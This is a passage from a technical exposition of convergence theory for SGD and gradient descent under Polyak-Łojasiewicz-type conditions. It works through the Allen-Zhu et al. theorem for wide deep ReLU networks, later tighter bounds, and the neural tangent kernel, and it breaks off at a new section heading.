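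The best step size is η = θ/(2β), which gives a contraction factor of 1 − θ²/(4κ) per step. A reduction by a factor of e therefore takes 4κ steps when θ = 1 and κ steps when θ = 2, the same as for strongly convex functions. Aiming makes progress proportional to the loss, without a factor of μ, so progress and noise again balance at a step size of order 1/β.

The table uses κ = κ̄ = 1,000 throughout, with a shared minimiser in every SGD row.

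| Method and assumptions | Step size | Component gradients per step | Steps per factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, PL | 1/β̄ | n | 1,000 |
| SGD, PL | 1/(1000β) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| SGD, PL, batch of 1,000 | about 1/(2β) | 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| SGD, quadratic growth and aiming with θ = 1 | 1/(2β) | 1 | 4,000 |
| SGD, quadratic growth and aiming with θ = 2 | 1/β | 1 | 1,000 |

At a thousand steps a second, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 17 minutes at the rate in the second row and 4 seconds at the rate in the fourth. The rates under PL are for the loss gap and the last two are for the squared distance, but smoothness and quadratic growth convert one into the other up to a constant factor.

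The proof is useful only if θ is not tiny, which is usually true near the minimisers. On a quadratic valley, ⟨∇F(w), w − w_p⟩ = 2F(w), so θ = 2. A function with smoothly varying second derivatives is approximately a quadratic valley close to its minimisers. If the matrix of second derivatives changes at most L times as fast as the weights move, Liu and colleagues prove that quadratic growth gives aiming with θ = 2 − 5Lr/(3μ) at every point within a distance r of the minimisers. They also prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy aiming near their initial weights.

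When the conditions hold only in a region, SGD must also stay inside it. Suppose they hold within 2r of the minimisers and SGD starts within √δ·r. The expected squared distance keeps shrinking while the weights are inside the region, so the probability that they ever get further than r away is at most δ. To guarantee a 99% chance of staying within r, this bound requires SGD to start within r/10.

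### Aiming at a curved set of minimisers

The parabola example shows why aiming must refer to the nearest minimiser. For F(w) = ½(w₂ − aw₁²)² with a > 0, the gradient is (w₂ − aw₁²)·(−2aw₁, 1). Its squared length is at least (w₂ − aw₁²)² = 2F(w), so F satisfies PL with μ = 1 everywhere.

Take a = 1 and the point (1, 1.5), where F is 0.125 and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The nearest point of the parabola is about (1.19, 1.42). The inner product of the gradient with the displacement from that point is 0.23, or 1.85 times the loss, so the negative gradient aims at the nearest minimiser with θ close to 2. The inner product with the displacement from the minimiser (0, 0) is 1·(−1) + 1.5·0.5 = −0.25. Because this is negative, a small step against the gradient moves away from the origin, and F is not quasar-convex around it.

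Choosing another minimiser doesn't help. For any minimiser (p, ap²) with p ≠ 0, the inner product at w = (0, γ) is γ(γ − ap²), which is again negative when 0 < γ < ap². The negative gradient there points straight down to the origin, while the chosen minimiser lies higher up and to the side. Liu and colleagues prove that these failures occur arbitrarily close to the origin, although aiming holds near it. Any proof that tracks the distance to one fixed minimiser therefore fails on this function.

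Where quasar-convexity holds, it gives a sublinear rate without PL or quadratic growth. Replacing w_p by w* in the proof above and choosing η = ζ/(2β) shows that the expected loss gap, averaged over T steps, is at most 2βD²/(ζ²T), where D = ‖w_0 − w*‖. This matches the 1/T rate for convex losses up to a factor of 4/ζ². Gower and colleagues prove a similar bound for the best of the first T iterates. Unlike in the convex case, the bound does not extend to the loss at the averaged weights, because a non-convex loss can be higher at the average of several points than at any of them.

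### Whether PL alone forces the slower rate

The proof under PL gives a bound of κκ̄, but a better bound might be provable. Bassily and colleagues left open whether the step size must depend on μ. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that PL alone appears too weak for a better rate, but they did not prove it.

The closest lower bound comes from Masiha and colleagues, again for gradients with variance at most σ². Under PL, every method that uses only such gradients needs on the order of κ̄σ²/(με) of them to reach a loss gap of ε, κ̄ times as many as for strongly convex functions. However, the bound is proportional to σ², so it becomes uninformative as the noise disappears.

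With a shared minimiser, the variance at a point with loss gap ε is at most 2βε. Setting σ² = 2βε turns the lower bound under PL into 2κκ̄ and the lower bound for strongly convex functions into 2κ, which match the known SGD rates in their dependence on the condition numbers. This suggests that κκ̄ may be the true dependence under PL. It does not prove it, because the variance in the hard problem need not fall with the loss, and the noisy gradients need not come from smooth losses that share a minimiser.

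If the second derivatives of F vary smoothly, F satisfies aiming with θ near 2 close to its minimisers. SGD that starts close enough then converges, with high probability, in order κ steps per factor of e. So if SGD always needs κκ̄ steps on some function, either it is slow before it gets close to the minimisers, or the function's second derivatives jump near them. The spiral function's second derivatives jump like this, because its valleys keep turning at every scale.

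### Smooth PL functions as least squares in disguise

PL looks much more general than strong convexity, but recent results show that smooth PL functions have a simple structure. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, prove that every infinitely differentiable function on ℝⁿ that satisfies PL everywhere has the form

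F(w) = F* + ‖φ(w)‖²

Here φ is a smooth map into a k-dimensional space, and near any point its k outputs can serve as k of the coordinates. In those coordinates F is a sum of squares. For the parabola example, φ(w) = (w₂ − aw₁²)/√2. The set of minimisers is a smooth surface that can shrink continuously to a point, so it cannot be a ring or consist of separate pieces.

*Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) extends this form to a weaker condition. The condition requires the gradient norm to have a positive lower bound at each loss level above the minimum and, close to the minimum, a lower bound proportional to the square root of the gap between the loss and its minimum. A standard form of logistic regression satisfies this condition but not PL, because its loss grows without limit far from the minimum while its gradient stays bounded.

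Karimi and colleagues report a 2025 result by Ben Nejma that PL functions with continuous second derivatives and a bounded set of minimisers are strongly convex near their solution. For example, w² + 3 sin²(w) is strongly convex near its minimum, where its second derivative is 8, but it is not convex everywhere, since its second derivative is −4 at π/2.

Neither result makes PL redundant for over-parameterised models. Ben Nejma's theorem does not apply when the minimisers form an unbounded set, as they do for the parabola or for least squares with more weights than examples. The theorem of Boumal and colleagues covers these functions, but its change of coordinates can stretch distances by different amounts in different places. Gradient descent and SGD follow different paths in the new coordinates, and the condition number changes, so a rate for ordinary least squares does not carry over.

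Both theorems also assume PL at every point, which implies that every stationary point is a global minimum. Karimi and colleagues note that the training objectives of standard neural networks have other stationary points. Proofs for networks therefore use the PL* condition, which requires the inequality only in a region such as a ball around the initial weights, and they must also show that training stays in that region.

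## The theorem for wide deep networks: almost convex and semi-smooth

In 2018, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a PL*-type lower bound on the gradient near the initial weights for deep ReLU networks, along with a substitute for smoothness. They also showed that training ends before the weights leave the region where both hold.

### The network, the data and the result

The network multiplies the input x_i by a random matrix A and applies ReLU to each entry of the result, which gives a vector h_{i,0} of m numbers. It then does the same with L further matrices:

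h_{i,ℓ} = max(0, W_ℓ h_{i,ℓ−1}) for ℓ = 1, …, L

A last matrix B turns h_{i,L} into d outputs. The width is m, and each row of a matrix W_ℓ, followed by its ReLU, is one neuron. The component loss is f_i(w) = ½‖B h_{i,L} − y_i‖². The initial weights are independent Gaussians, with variance 2/m in A and the W_ℓ and 1/d in B.

Training changes only W_1, …, W_L, so w consists of these Lm² weights. Allen-Zhu and colleagues froze the output layer B because, if every layer learns, then for some choices of the parameters training behaves as if only the last layer did. Fitting the last layer alone is a convex problem, and we would learn little about deep networks from a theorem about it. They note that their result extends to training all the layers together.

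They assume that every input has length 1 and that any two inputs are at least δ apart, where δ is at most a constant divided by L. The labels must be bounded but are otherwise arbitrary, so they may be random. If m is at least some polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, times d, then with probability close to 1 over the initial weights, gradient descent reaches F ≤ ε in a number of steps of order

(n⁶L²/δ²) · log(1/ε)

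SGD with batch size b needs on the order of (n⁷L²/(bδ²)) · log²m · log(1/ε) steps. Both counts omit a term inside the last logarithm that grows slowly with n and m. F here is the average loss, while the paper uses the sum, so some powers of n and the step sizes below differ from the paper's, but the step counts are the same.

### The gradient bound

If w is close enough to the initial weights w_0, the gradient satisfies

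c·(δm/(dn³))·F(w) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ C·(Lm/d)·F(w)

where c and C are fixed constants. For the summed loss, the two factors are δm/(dn²) and Lnm/d.

The lower bound is the PL* condition with μ of order δm/(dn³). It implies that every critical point (a point with zero gradient) in the region has zero loss. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in the region at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the objective "almost convex" for this reason, but the term overstates the result. The theorem bounds the size of the gradient from below but does not show that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive semidefinite or even nearly so. The parabola loss from the previous section, for example, satisfies PL everywhere without being convex.

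The upper bound follows from a bound on each example's gradient, ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ C·(Lm/d)·f_i(w). This is the noise bound from the proof for smooth losses with a shared minimiser, with C·Lm/d in place of 2β.

The width appears in both bounds and cancels in their ratio, which is of order Ln³/δ, so a wider network is no better conditioned according to this theorem. Width instead helps by reducing how far the weights need to move.

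### Why ReLU networks need a different smoothness condition

A lower bound on the gradient does not guarantee that a step reduces the loss, because the gradient may change abruptly along the way. For smooth functions, the bowl of curvature β limits this change, but ReLU networks have no such bowl. For example, a model with one weight, output max(0, w) and label −1 has loss ½(max(0, w) + 1)². The derivative is 0 for negative w and jumps to 1 at w = 0. A step of length s from just below zero raises the loss by about s. A smooth function with zero gradient could rise by at most (β/2)s², which for any β is far less than s when s is small enough. According to *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025), uniform smoothness bounds fail even for shallow ReLU networks with smooth losses, and typical training runs cannot avoid crossing such kinks.

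The jump does have a useful property. The derivative of the loss is the prediction error times the derivative of the output, so a kink in the output changes it by an amount proportional to the error, or √F. Kinks therefore matter less and less as the model fits its data. Fang, Fan and Friedlander, in *Fast Convergence of Stochastic Subgradient Method Under Interpolation*, turn this into a general inequality. If the model's output changes at most G times as fast as its weights, and the loss is a smooth convex function of the output with smoothness constant 1 and minimum value zero, then for any change v of the weights

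f_i(w + v) ≤ f_i(w) + ⟨∇f_i(w), v⟩ + (G²/2)‖v‖² + 2G‖v‖·√(2f_i(w))

The last term comes from the kinks. Fang and colleagues show that when the objective is convex and the model interpolates, SGD still needs only about 1/ε steps, or log(1/ε) if the objective is strongly convex, as it does for smooth losses.

Without convexity, this inequality is too weak to show that a gradient step decreases F. For a step v = −η∇F(w), the kink term is 2ηG‖∇F(w)‖√(2F(w)). Since ‖∇F(w)‖ is at most G√(2F(w)), this term is at least 2η‖∇F(w)‖², twice the first-order decrease of η‖∇F(w)‖². Changing the step size doesn't help, because the kink term and the first-order decrease are both proportional to η.

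For wide networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a version in which the kink term shrinks near the initial weights. Let |v| be the length of the part of v that belongs to the layer with the largest change. If w is within ω of w_0 and |v| is at most ω, then

F(w + v) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), v⟩ + C·ω^{1/3}·L²·√(m·log m/d)·√F(w)·|v| + C·(L²m/d)·|v|²

This is semi-smoothness. The last term is the usual quadratic one. The term before it is proportional to |v|, as in the inequality of Fang and colleagues, but the factor ω^{1/3} makes it as small as needed when the region is small enough. The simplified statement in the main text of the 2018 paper omits this factor and is too loose for the convergence proof, for the same reason as the general inequality, so the proof uses the detailed version.

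### The linear rate for gradient descent

Substitute v = −η∇F(w_t) into the semi-smoothness bound. The inner product becomes −η‖∇F(w_t)‖², and the gradient bound puts this at −cη(δm/(dn³))F(w_t) or below. In the other two terms, |∇F(w_t)|² is at most of order (m/d)F(w_t), because the upper bound for a single layer has no factor L. Every term is now a multiple of F(w_t):

F(w_{t+1}) ≤ [1 − c·η·δm/(dn³) + C·η·ω^{1/3}·L²·√(log m)·m/d + C·η²·L²m²/d²] · F(w_t)

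The subtracted term is the progress. The term with ω comes from the kinks, and the term with η² comes from the curvature. Both must be much smaller than the progress for the rate to be linear.

A small step takes care of the curvature term. It is at most a quarter of the progress if η is of order δd/(n³L²m) or less. The kink term is proportional to η, like the progress, so a smaller step does not help. The only way to reduce it is to keep the weights close to w_0. It is at most a quarter of the progress if

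ω ≤ c·δ³/(n⁹L⁶·(log m)^{3/2})

With both conditions in place and η as large as allowed,

F(w_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − c·δ²/(n⁶L²)) · F(w_t)

This is the linear rate, and reducing the loss by a factor of e takes n⁶L²/δ² steps, up to a constant. That step count is the square of Ln³/δ, the ratio between the two gradient bounds. It matches the rate exp(−T/(κκ̄)) from the proof for SGD under PL, with β and β̄ both of order Lm/d and μ of order δm/(dn³). The bound for gradient descent also contains the squared ratio, because the proof replaces the squared gradient in the curvature term with its upper bound.

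### Why the weights stay near their start

The rate holds only while the weights are within ω of w_0, so the proof must show that gradient descent never leaves this region. In one step, a layer moves by at most η√(Cm/d)·√F(w_t), because its gradient is at most √(Cm/d)·√F(w_t). If the loss has fallen by a factor 1 − q at every step so far, then √F(w_t) is at most (1 − q/2)^t·√F(w_0). These step lengths form a geometric series, whose sum stays finite however long the run:

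total distance ≤ η·√(Cm/d)·(2/q)·√F(w_0)

Here q is of order ηδm/(dn³), so η cancels. The initial loss F(w_0) is at most of order log²m, and the distance is at most of order

n³·√d·log m/(δ√m)

The proof uses induction to avoid circularity, because the linear rate depends on the weights moving only a short distance, and the bound on that distance depends on the rate. If the weights have stayed in the region up to step t, the loss has fallen at the linear rate until then, so the distance bound also covers step t + 1.

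The allowed radius hardly depends on m, while the distance travelled shrinks like 1/√m. A wide enough network therefore reaches zero loss before it can leave the region. Setting the distance equal to the radius gives the width that the theorem requires:

m ≥ C·n²⁴L¹²d·log⁵m/δ⁸

The n²⁴ comes from a factor of n³ in the distance and a factor of n⁹ in the radius. Together these give n¹², which is squared because the distance falls only like 1/√m.

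Such a small movement can fit arbitrary labels because the effects of small changes to all the weights add up. A change of length |v| in the weights can alter the outputs by as much as L√(m/d)·|v|, so a movement proportional to 1/√m is enough to change the outputs by an amount that does not depend on m.

### The linear rate for SGD

Let g be the average gradient of b randomly drawn examples. In any one layer, the squared norm of the gradient of f_i is at most of order (m/d)f_i(w_t). The average of f_i over the random draw is F, so E|g|² is at most of order (m/d)F(w_t). This bound, which also holds for gradient descent, makes the noise go to zero with the loss, as in the convex case. The semi-smoothness bound then gives the same inequality as before for the expected loss after one step.

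The bounds hold only inside the region, and an unlucky run of SGD could leave it, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues need a guarantee for individual runs. If an expected decrease were enough, SGD could use the same step size as gradient descent, even with a single example per step. They track the logarithm of the loss, which falls on average by at least an amount of order ηδm/(dn³) per step. A single step can raise it by up to order ηLm√n/(d√b), because one example may account for the entire loss of the data set.

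Chance fluctuations grow like the square root of the number of steps, while the average decrease grows in proportion to it. After t steps, with high probability, the fluctuations are at most √t·log m times the largest single increase. The decrease exceeds them once t is of order

n⁷L²·log²m/(bδ²)

Until then the loss may rise, but the proof limits the rise to a constant factor. This requires η to be of order bδd/(n⁴L²m·log²m), which is smaller than the step for gradient descent by a factor of n·log²m/b. From then on the loss falls at a linear rate, the step lengths again have a finite sum, and the weights stay within a distance of order n^{3.5}√d·log m/(δ√(bm)). The factor log²m in η is needed because the theorem allows a failure probability of only about exp(−log²m).

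The theorem gives SGD no advantage in the number of component gradients computed. To reduce the loss by a factor of e, gradient descent needs n⁶L²/δ² steps of n gradients each, and SGD needs n⁷L²·log²m/(bδ²) steps of b gradients each. For any batch size b, the totals differ only by the factor log²m.

### Where the two bounds come from

The proofs of both bounds start with the lengths of the signals at the random initial weights. If h has length 1, each entry of W_ℓh is a Gaussian number with variance 2/m, so the squared length of W_ℓh is about 2. ReLU sets about half of the entries to zero, which brings the squared length back to about 1. The random deviations average out in a wide layer, so every signal h_{i,ℓ} has length close to 1 at every depth.

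The gradient passes through the same matrices in reverse, and the proof has to show that it does not explode either. A single layer can double the length of some vectors, so multiplying the worst cases over 100 layers gives a bound of 10³⁰ on the growth. But the matrices are independent, so a vector stretched by one layer is unlikely to be stretched by the next. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that a product of any number of the layers, with their ReLUs, stretches a vector by at most order √L. They also prove that the signals of two different inputs remain at least order δ apart in every layer. The separation may shrink by a fraction of order δ per layer, so they assume that δ is at most a constant divided by L.

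The next step concerns weights that have moved by up to ω. Moving the weights shifts the vector of numbers that enter a layer's ReLUs by a length r of at most order ωL^{3/2}. A neuron switches on or off only if the shift at that neuron exceeds the number it receives, which is typically about 1/√m in size. Take any threshold ξ. About ξm^{3/2} of the m neurons receive a number smaller than ξ, and all of them might switch. Each other switch uses up about ξ² of the squared shift r², so there are at most about r²/ξ² of these. The two counts balance at ξ = r^{2/3}/√m, and the total is then of order

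m·r^{2/3} = m·ω^{2/3}·L

With L = 10 and ω = 10⁻⁹, at most about one neuron in 100,000 switches, if the constant is one. The square root of this fraction produces the factor ω^{1/3} in the semi-smoothness bound. The limit on switches holds for every movement of size ω at once. The proof requires this because the change in the weights during training depends on their initial values.

The lower bound on the gradient is harder to prove, because the gradients of different examples could cancel in the average. Allen-Zhu and colleagues take the example with the largest loss, call it example 1, and look for neurons in the last hidden layer that are almost exactly at their switching point for this example but not for any other. Such neurons exist because the signals of different examples are at least order δ apart, and they make up about a δ/n fraction of the layer. A tiny random change to one of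 these neurons' initial weights switches it on or off for example 1 with equal probability and leaves its state unchanged for all the others. Example 1's contribution to the neuron's gradient is therefore present or absent at random, while the sum of the other contributions is fixed. That sum cannot both cancel the contribution when it is present and be zero when it is absent, so the neuron's gradient is large in at least one of the two cases.

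Adding up the contributions of these neurons gives a squared gradient of order (δm/n)·f_1(w)/d for the summed loss. Averaging the loss over n examples divides the squared gradient by n², and f_1(w) is at least F(w), which gives the lower bound δm/(dn³)·F(w). A further argument extends this bound from a fixed set of prediction errors to all possible ones, and the limit on how many neurons switch extends it from w_0 to nearby weights.

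The quadratic term in the semi-smoothness bound comes from the squared change in the network's outputs. Changing the weights by v changes each hidden signal by at most order L^{3/2}|v| and the outputs by at most order L√(m/d)·|v|, so the squared change in the outputs is at most order L²m/d·|v|². The kink term measures how much the pattern of active neurons changes over the step, multiplied by the prediction error.

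### What the rate means in practice

For n = 1,000 examples, L = 10 layers and δ = 0.1, with all constants set to one, the ratio of the two gradient bounds, Ln³/δ, is 10¹¹. This ratio plays the role of a condition number. For a smooth function satisfying PL, gradient descent would need about 10¹¹ steps to reduce the loss by a factor of e, which is about three years at a thousand steps a second. The theorem guarantees that reduction only after the square of this number, 10²² steps, or about 300 billion years at the same speed. Over a million steps, the guaranteed reduction in the loss is one part in 10¹⁶.

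The required width for one output is 10⁹², even without the factor log⁵m. This exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰.

The theorem therefore cannot explain how quickly real networks train, but it proves that for a deep, non-convex and non-smooth model, the number of steps can depend on ε only through log(1/ε), with other factors polynomial in n, L and 1/δ. Earlier results for deep networks needed exponential growth with depth or infinite width. A concurrent result by Simon Du and colleagues covered only gradient descent with smooth activations, and its bounds for fully connected networks grow exponentially with depth.

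Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomial bounds may be too large for practical use. They did not try to tighten the bounds, and they attribute most of their size to the worst-case treatment of the kinks, which smooth activations would not need. The theorem also covers the hardest labels and the hardest data set with separation δ, and typical data may be much easier. Real training often leaves the region the theorem covers, although their plots of the loss along training runs show similar behaviour outside it.

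### Smaller polynomials

Within a year, Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, had greatly reduced the exponents in the same setting. They made three changes to the proof for gradient descent:

- They count the neurons near a switching point for every example, not only for the one with the largest loss. Different examples have different neurons of this kind, so the lower bound improves by a factor of n, to δm/(dn²)·F(w).
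- They use a step size of order d/(L²m), which does not shrink with n or δ. Each step then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η‖∇F(w_t)‖². This removes the square from the step count, which becomes of order (n²L²/δ)·log(1/ε).
- They bound the distance by the decrease in √F. A step moves the weights by η‖∇F(w_t)‖, and under the gradient bound this is at most a constant times √(dn²/(δm))·(√F(w_t) − √F(w_{t+1})). Adding up the steps cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the distance is at most of order √(dn²F(w_0)/(δm)).

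The last bound is the discrete version of the path-length argument used to prove that PL implies quadratic growth. Together, the changes reduce the required width to order n⁸L¹²d/δ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the guarantees for n = 1,000, L = 10, δ = 0.1 and one output, with constants and logarithms set to one. The last two columns give the work needed to reduce the loss by a factor of e.

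| Guarantee | Width | Steps | Component gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, gradient descent | 10⁹² | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, SGD, batch of 1 | at least 10⁹² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Zou and Gu, gradient descent | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Zou and Gu, SGD, batch of 1 | 10⁷¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |

At a thousand steps a second, 10⁹ steps take about 12 days. The improved guarantee for SGD is much worse than the one for gradient descent, because SGD moves further from its starting point and must take smaller steps to stay in the region. In the convex theory, when the component losses share a minimiser, SGD never needs more component gradients than gradient descent. The proofs for deep networks keep the linear rate but not this advantage, so they do not explain why SGD with small batches needs less computation in practice.

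*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) gives a much simpler proof for gradient descent by training the output layer too. Collect the last hidden signals of all n examples in a matrix H and the prediction errors in a matrix R. The gradient of the summed loss ½‖R‖² with respect to the output weights is HᵀR, whose length is at least α‖R‖, where α is the smallest singular value of H. This is PL with constant α². α is positive when no example's signal is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least n neurons in the last hidden layer. The proof then only has to show that H does not change much. It bounds the distance the weights move with the same geometric series, and it does not need to count switching neurons because the hidden signals change continuously with the weights even when the gradient jumps.

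Under a common random initialisation, Nguyen's theorem requires one wide layer of order n² neurons for networks with one hidden layer. Deep networks need one layer slightly wider than n³ and smaller initial output weights, but their other layers can be much narrower. For n = 1,000, the deep-network bound is about a billion neurons instead of 10⁴⁰. The inputs must be random draws from a suitable distribution. The lower bound on the gradient comes entirely from the output layer, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues froze so that their theorem would not reduce to a convex problem, so Nguyen's proof shows that training the hidden layers does no harm but does not show that it helps.

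Other proofs apply to networks closer to realistic sizes. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports a result by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi that gradient descent converges at a linear rate on networks with one hidden layer if the number of parameters exceeds the square of the number of examples, which is a million parameters for 1,000 examples. For deep networks, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) bounds the conditioning at the initial weights when the layers have width close to n/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the first layer's signals for each pair of examples. Nearly identical inputs make λ₁ small, so the required width can still be large.

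The same approach extends beyond fully connected networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues adapted their proof to simple convolutional and residual networks and to other losses. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, converges at a linear rate if the tangent kernels of the attention layers stay well conditioned throughout training.

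The guarantees are weaker without a condition on the width. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives the first convergence rate for gradient descent that holds without assumptions about the width, depth, data or initial weights. The rate is for convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the training loss may still be high.

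## Why wide networks behave like convex problems near their initial weights

The linear rate for wide networks depends on a lower bound on the gradient, and for squared loss a single matrix determines that bound. Let u_i(w) be the network's output on example i, a single number, and let r_i = u_i(w) − y_i be its error. The component loss is f_i = ½r_i², and its gradient is r_i∇u_i(w). The *tangent kernel* K(w) is the n × n matrix of inner products between the output gradients:

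K_ij = ⟨∇u_i(w), ∇u_j(w)⟩

Averaging the component gradients and taking the squared length gives

‖∇F(w)‖² = (1/n²) · rᵀK(w)r

If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K(w), then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², and ‖r‖² is 2nF(w). So

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ (λ/n) · F(w)

This is the PL inequality with μ = λ/n, and PL* holds on any region where λ stays above some positive value. Liu, Zhu and Belkin build their theory on this identity in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. They also show that the inequality can hold for all labels only if λ is positive. If λ = 0, then Kr = 0 for some non-zero error vector r, and labels that produce r make the gradient zero while the loss is positive. λ can be positive only if the network has at least n weights.

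In linear regression, ∇u_i is the input x_i, so K does not depend on w. K/n then has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix H of second derivatives of F. If the inputs are linearly independent, λ/n is the constant μ₊ that determined the rate for over-parameterised least squares.

### A kernel for two examples

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and the output

u(w; x) = (1/√m) · [a_1·max(0, ⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + a_m·max(0, ⟨w_m, x⟩)]

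The signs a_k are set to +1 or −1 at random and stay fixed. Training changes the weight vectors w_k, which start as standard Gaussian vectors. The gradient with respect to w_k is a_k·x/√m if neuron k is active on x, and zero otherwise. K_ij is therefore ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. In a wide network, that fraction is (180° − φ)/360° for two inputs at an angle φ.

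The table compares two pairs of unit-length inputs. Here ‖∇f_i‖² = 2K_ii·f_i, so K_ii = ½ plays the role of β, and κ = ½/μ.

| Angle between inputs | K_11 and K_22 | K_12 | Eigenvalues of K | μ = λ/2 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1° | 0.5 | 0.4971 | 0.9971 and 0.0029 | 0.0014 | 350 |

When the two inputs are 1° apart, how fast the loss falls depends on the pattern of errors. Errors of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give a loss of 0.5, but the squared gradient is 0.499 for (1, 1) and 0.0014 for (1, −1). The output gradients at the two inputs are almost the same, so the contributions of opposite errors to the loss gradient nearly cancel. Fitting different labels therefore depends mainly on the neurons that are active on only one of the inputs, about one in 180.

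A linear model with inputs 1° apart has a κ of about 13,000. The ReLU network has a smaller κ because its λ shrinks in proportion to the angle, while the linear model's λ shrinks with the square of the angle. This agrees with the gradient bound of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which is linear in the separation δ.

### The linearised network

The tangent kernel is also the kernel of a simpler model, the first-order approximation of the network around its initial weights:

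u_i^lin(w) = u_i(w_0) + ⟨∇u_i(w_0), w − w_0⟩

This model is linear in the weights, though still non-linear in the input x. Minimising its squared loss is therefore a least-squares problem in v = w − w_0, with the gradients ∇u_i(w_0) as inputs and y_i − u_i(w_0) as labels. Fitting the labels exactly means solving one equation per example with one unknown per weight, so an over-parameterised network has more unknowns than equations. If λ is positive at w_0, the gradients are linearly independent and the equations have a solution for any labels.

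The linearised problem is convex, its component losses share a minimiser, and it curves upward in every direction in which SGD moves, so the proof of the linear rate for least squares applies to it. With step size 1/β, where β is the largest K_ii, each SGD step multiplies the expected squared distance to the nearest solution by at most 1 − λ/(nβ). For the two pairs of inputs above, SGD needs at most 2 steps at 90° and 350 steps at 1° to reduce this distance by a factor of e.

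The distance from w_0 to the nearest solution is √(r_0ᵀK⁻¹r_0), where r_0 is the vector of initial errors. For r_0 = (1, −1), the distance is 2 when the two inputs are 90° apart and about 26 when they are 1° apart. A small eigenvalue of K therefore slows training and also moves the weights further from w_0, where the linear approximation is less accurate.

### Why width keeps the network near its linearisation

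Suppose for now that the activation is smooth and that training moves each neuron's weights by about 1/√m. To first order, each neuron then changes the output by about 1/m, because the output formula contains another factor of 1/√m. As in the previous section, these changes can add up to order 1, enough to fit a label. Each neuron's second-order effect is only about 1/m^{3/2}, and m of them add up to about 1/√m, so widening the network shrinks the higher-order effects while the total linear effect stays the same size.

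A ReLU has no curvature except where it switches on or off. In the 90° example with m = 10,000 and r_0 = (1, −1), moving to the linearised solution shifts the number that each active neuron receives by 0.02. These numbers start out as standard Gaussians, so only about 0.4% of neurons change between on and off for a given input. The real output differs from the linearised one by about 0.004, compared with the change of 1 needed to fit the label. This discrepancy also falls like 1/√m.

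When two inputs are 1° apart, most of the fitting must come from neurons that are active on only one of them. The linearised solution shifts these neurons by 350/√m, or 3.5 when m = 10,000. But they are close to their switching point, with pre-activations typically no larger than about 0.02, and the shift stays below 0.02 only when m is more than about 300 million.

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. As Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe their result, the kernel stays exactly at its initial value throughout training when the width is infinite. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a version for finite width, with deep ReLU networks and one output. If no layer has moved by more than ω from its initial weights, then, up to logarithmic factors:

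- the gradient of the output has changed by at most a fraction L³ω^{1/3} of its length;
- the output differs from the linearised output by at most L³ω^{4/3}√m;
- each entry of the tangent kernel has changed by at most a fraction L³ω^{1/3} of its natural scale.

In their scaling, training moves the weights by a distance proportional to 1/√m. Substituting this for ω makes all three error bounds proportional to m^{−1/6}, so reducing the guaranteed error by a factor of 10 requires a million times more neurons, whereas the small example needed only a hundred times more. The general bound is weaker because it has to hold for every movement of size ω, including ones that switch as many neurons as they can.

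### Why the loss is still not convex

The linearised loss is convex, but the network's own loss is generally not convex on any ball around a minimiser, however small. Liu, Zhu and Belkin give a geometric argument for this. Fitting n examples with p > n weights means solving n equations in p unknowns, and the solutions typically form a surface of dimension p − n. The minimisers of a convex function on a ball form a convex set. If the network's loss were convex on a ball around a solution, the part of the surface inside that ball would therefore have to be flat, but non-linear equations usually have curved solution sets, like the parabola in the section on substitutes for convexity.

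The second derivatives lead to the same conclusion. For squared loss,

∇²F(w) = (1/n) · Σ ∇u_i∇u_iᵀ + (1/n) · Σ r_i∇²u_i

The first sum never contributes downward curvature, but it is zero in at least p − n directions. The second sum is zero at a minimiser, where all the errors are zero. Close to the minimiser, the errors are small but can have either sign, and reversing their signs reverses the curvature that the second sum contributes. So in the directions where the first sum is zero, F curves downwards on one side of the minimiser or the other. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that F is not convex in any neighbourhood of a zero-loss minimiser if the output gradients there are not all zero and at least one ∇²u_i has rank above 2n.

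For example, the parabola loss ½(w₂ − w₁²)² has curvature −2s along w₁ at the point (0, s). This is negative for every s > 0, however close the point is to the minimiser (0, 0), and positive for s < 0. The tangent kernel is the single number 1 + 4w₁², and its smallest value, 1, is the PL constant from the earlier section.

Unlike wide networks, models with fewer weights than examples usually have isolated minimisers with positive curvature in every direction, so the loss is convex nearby. But their tangent kernel is always singular, so PL* cannot hold for all labels.

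### PL* on a ball

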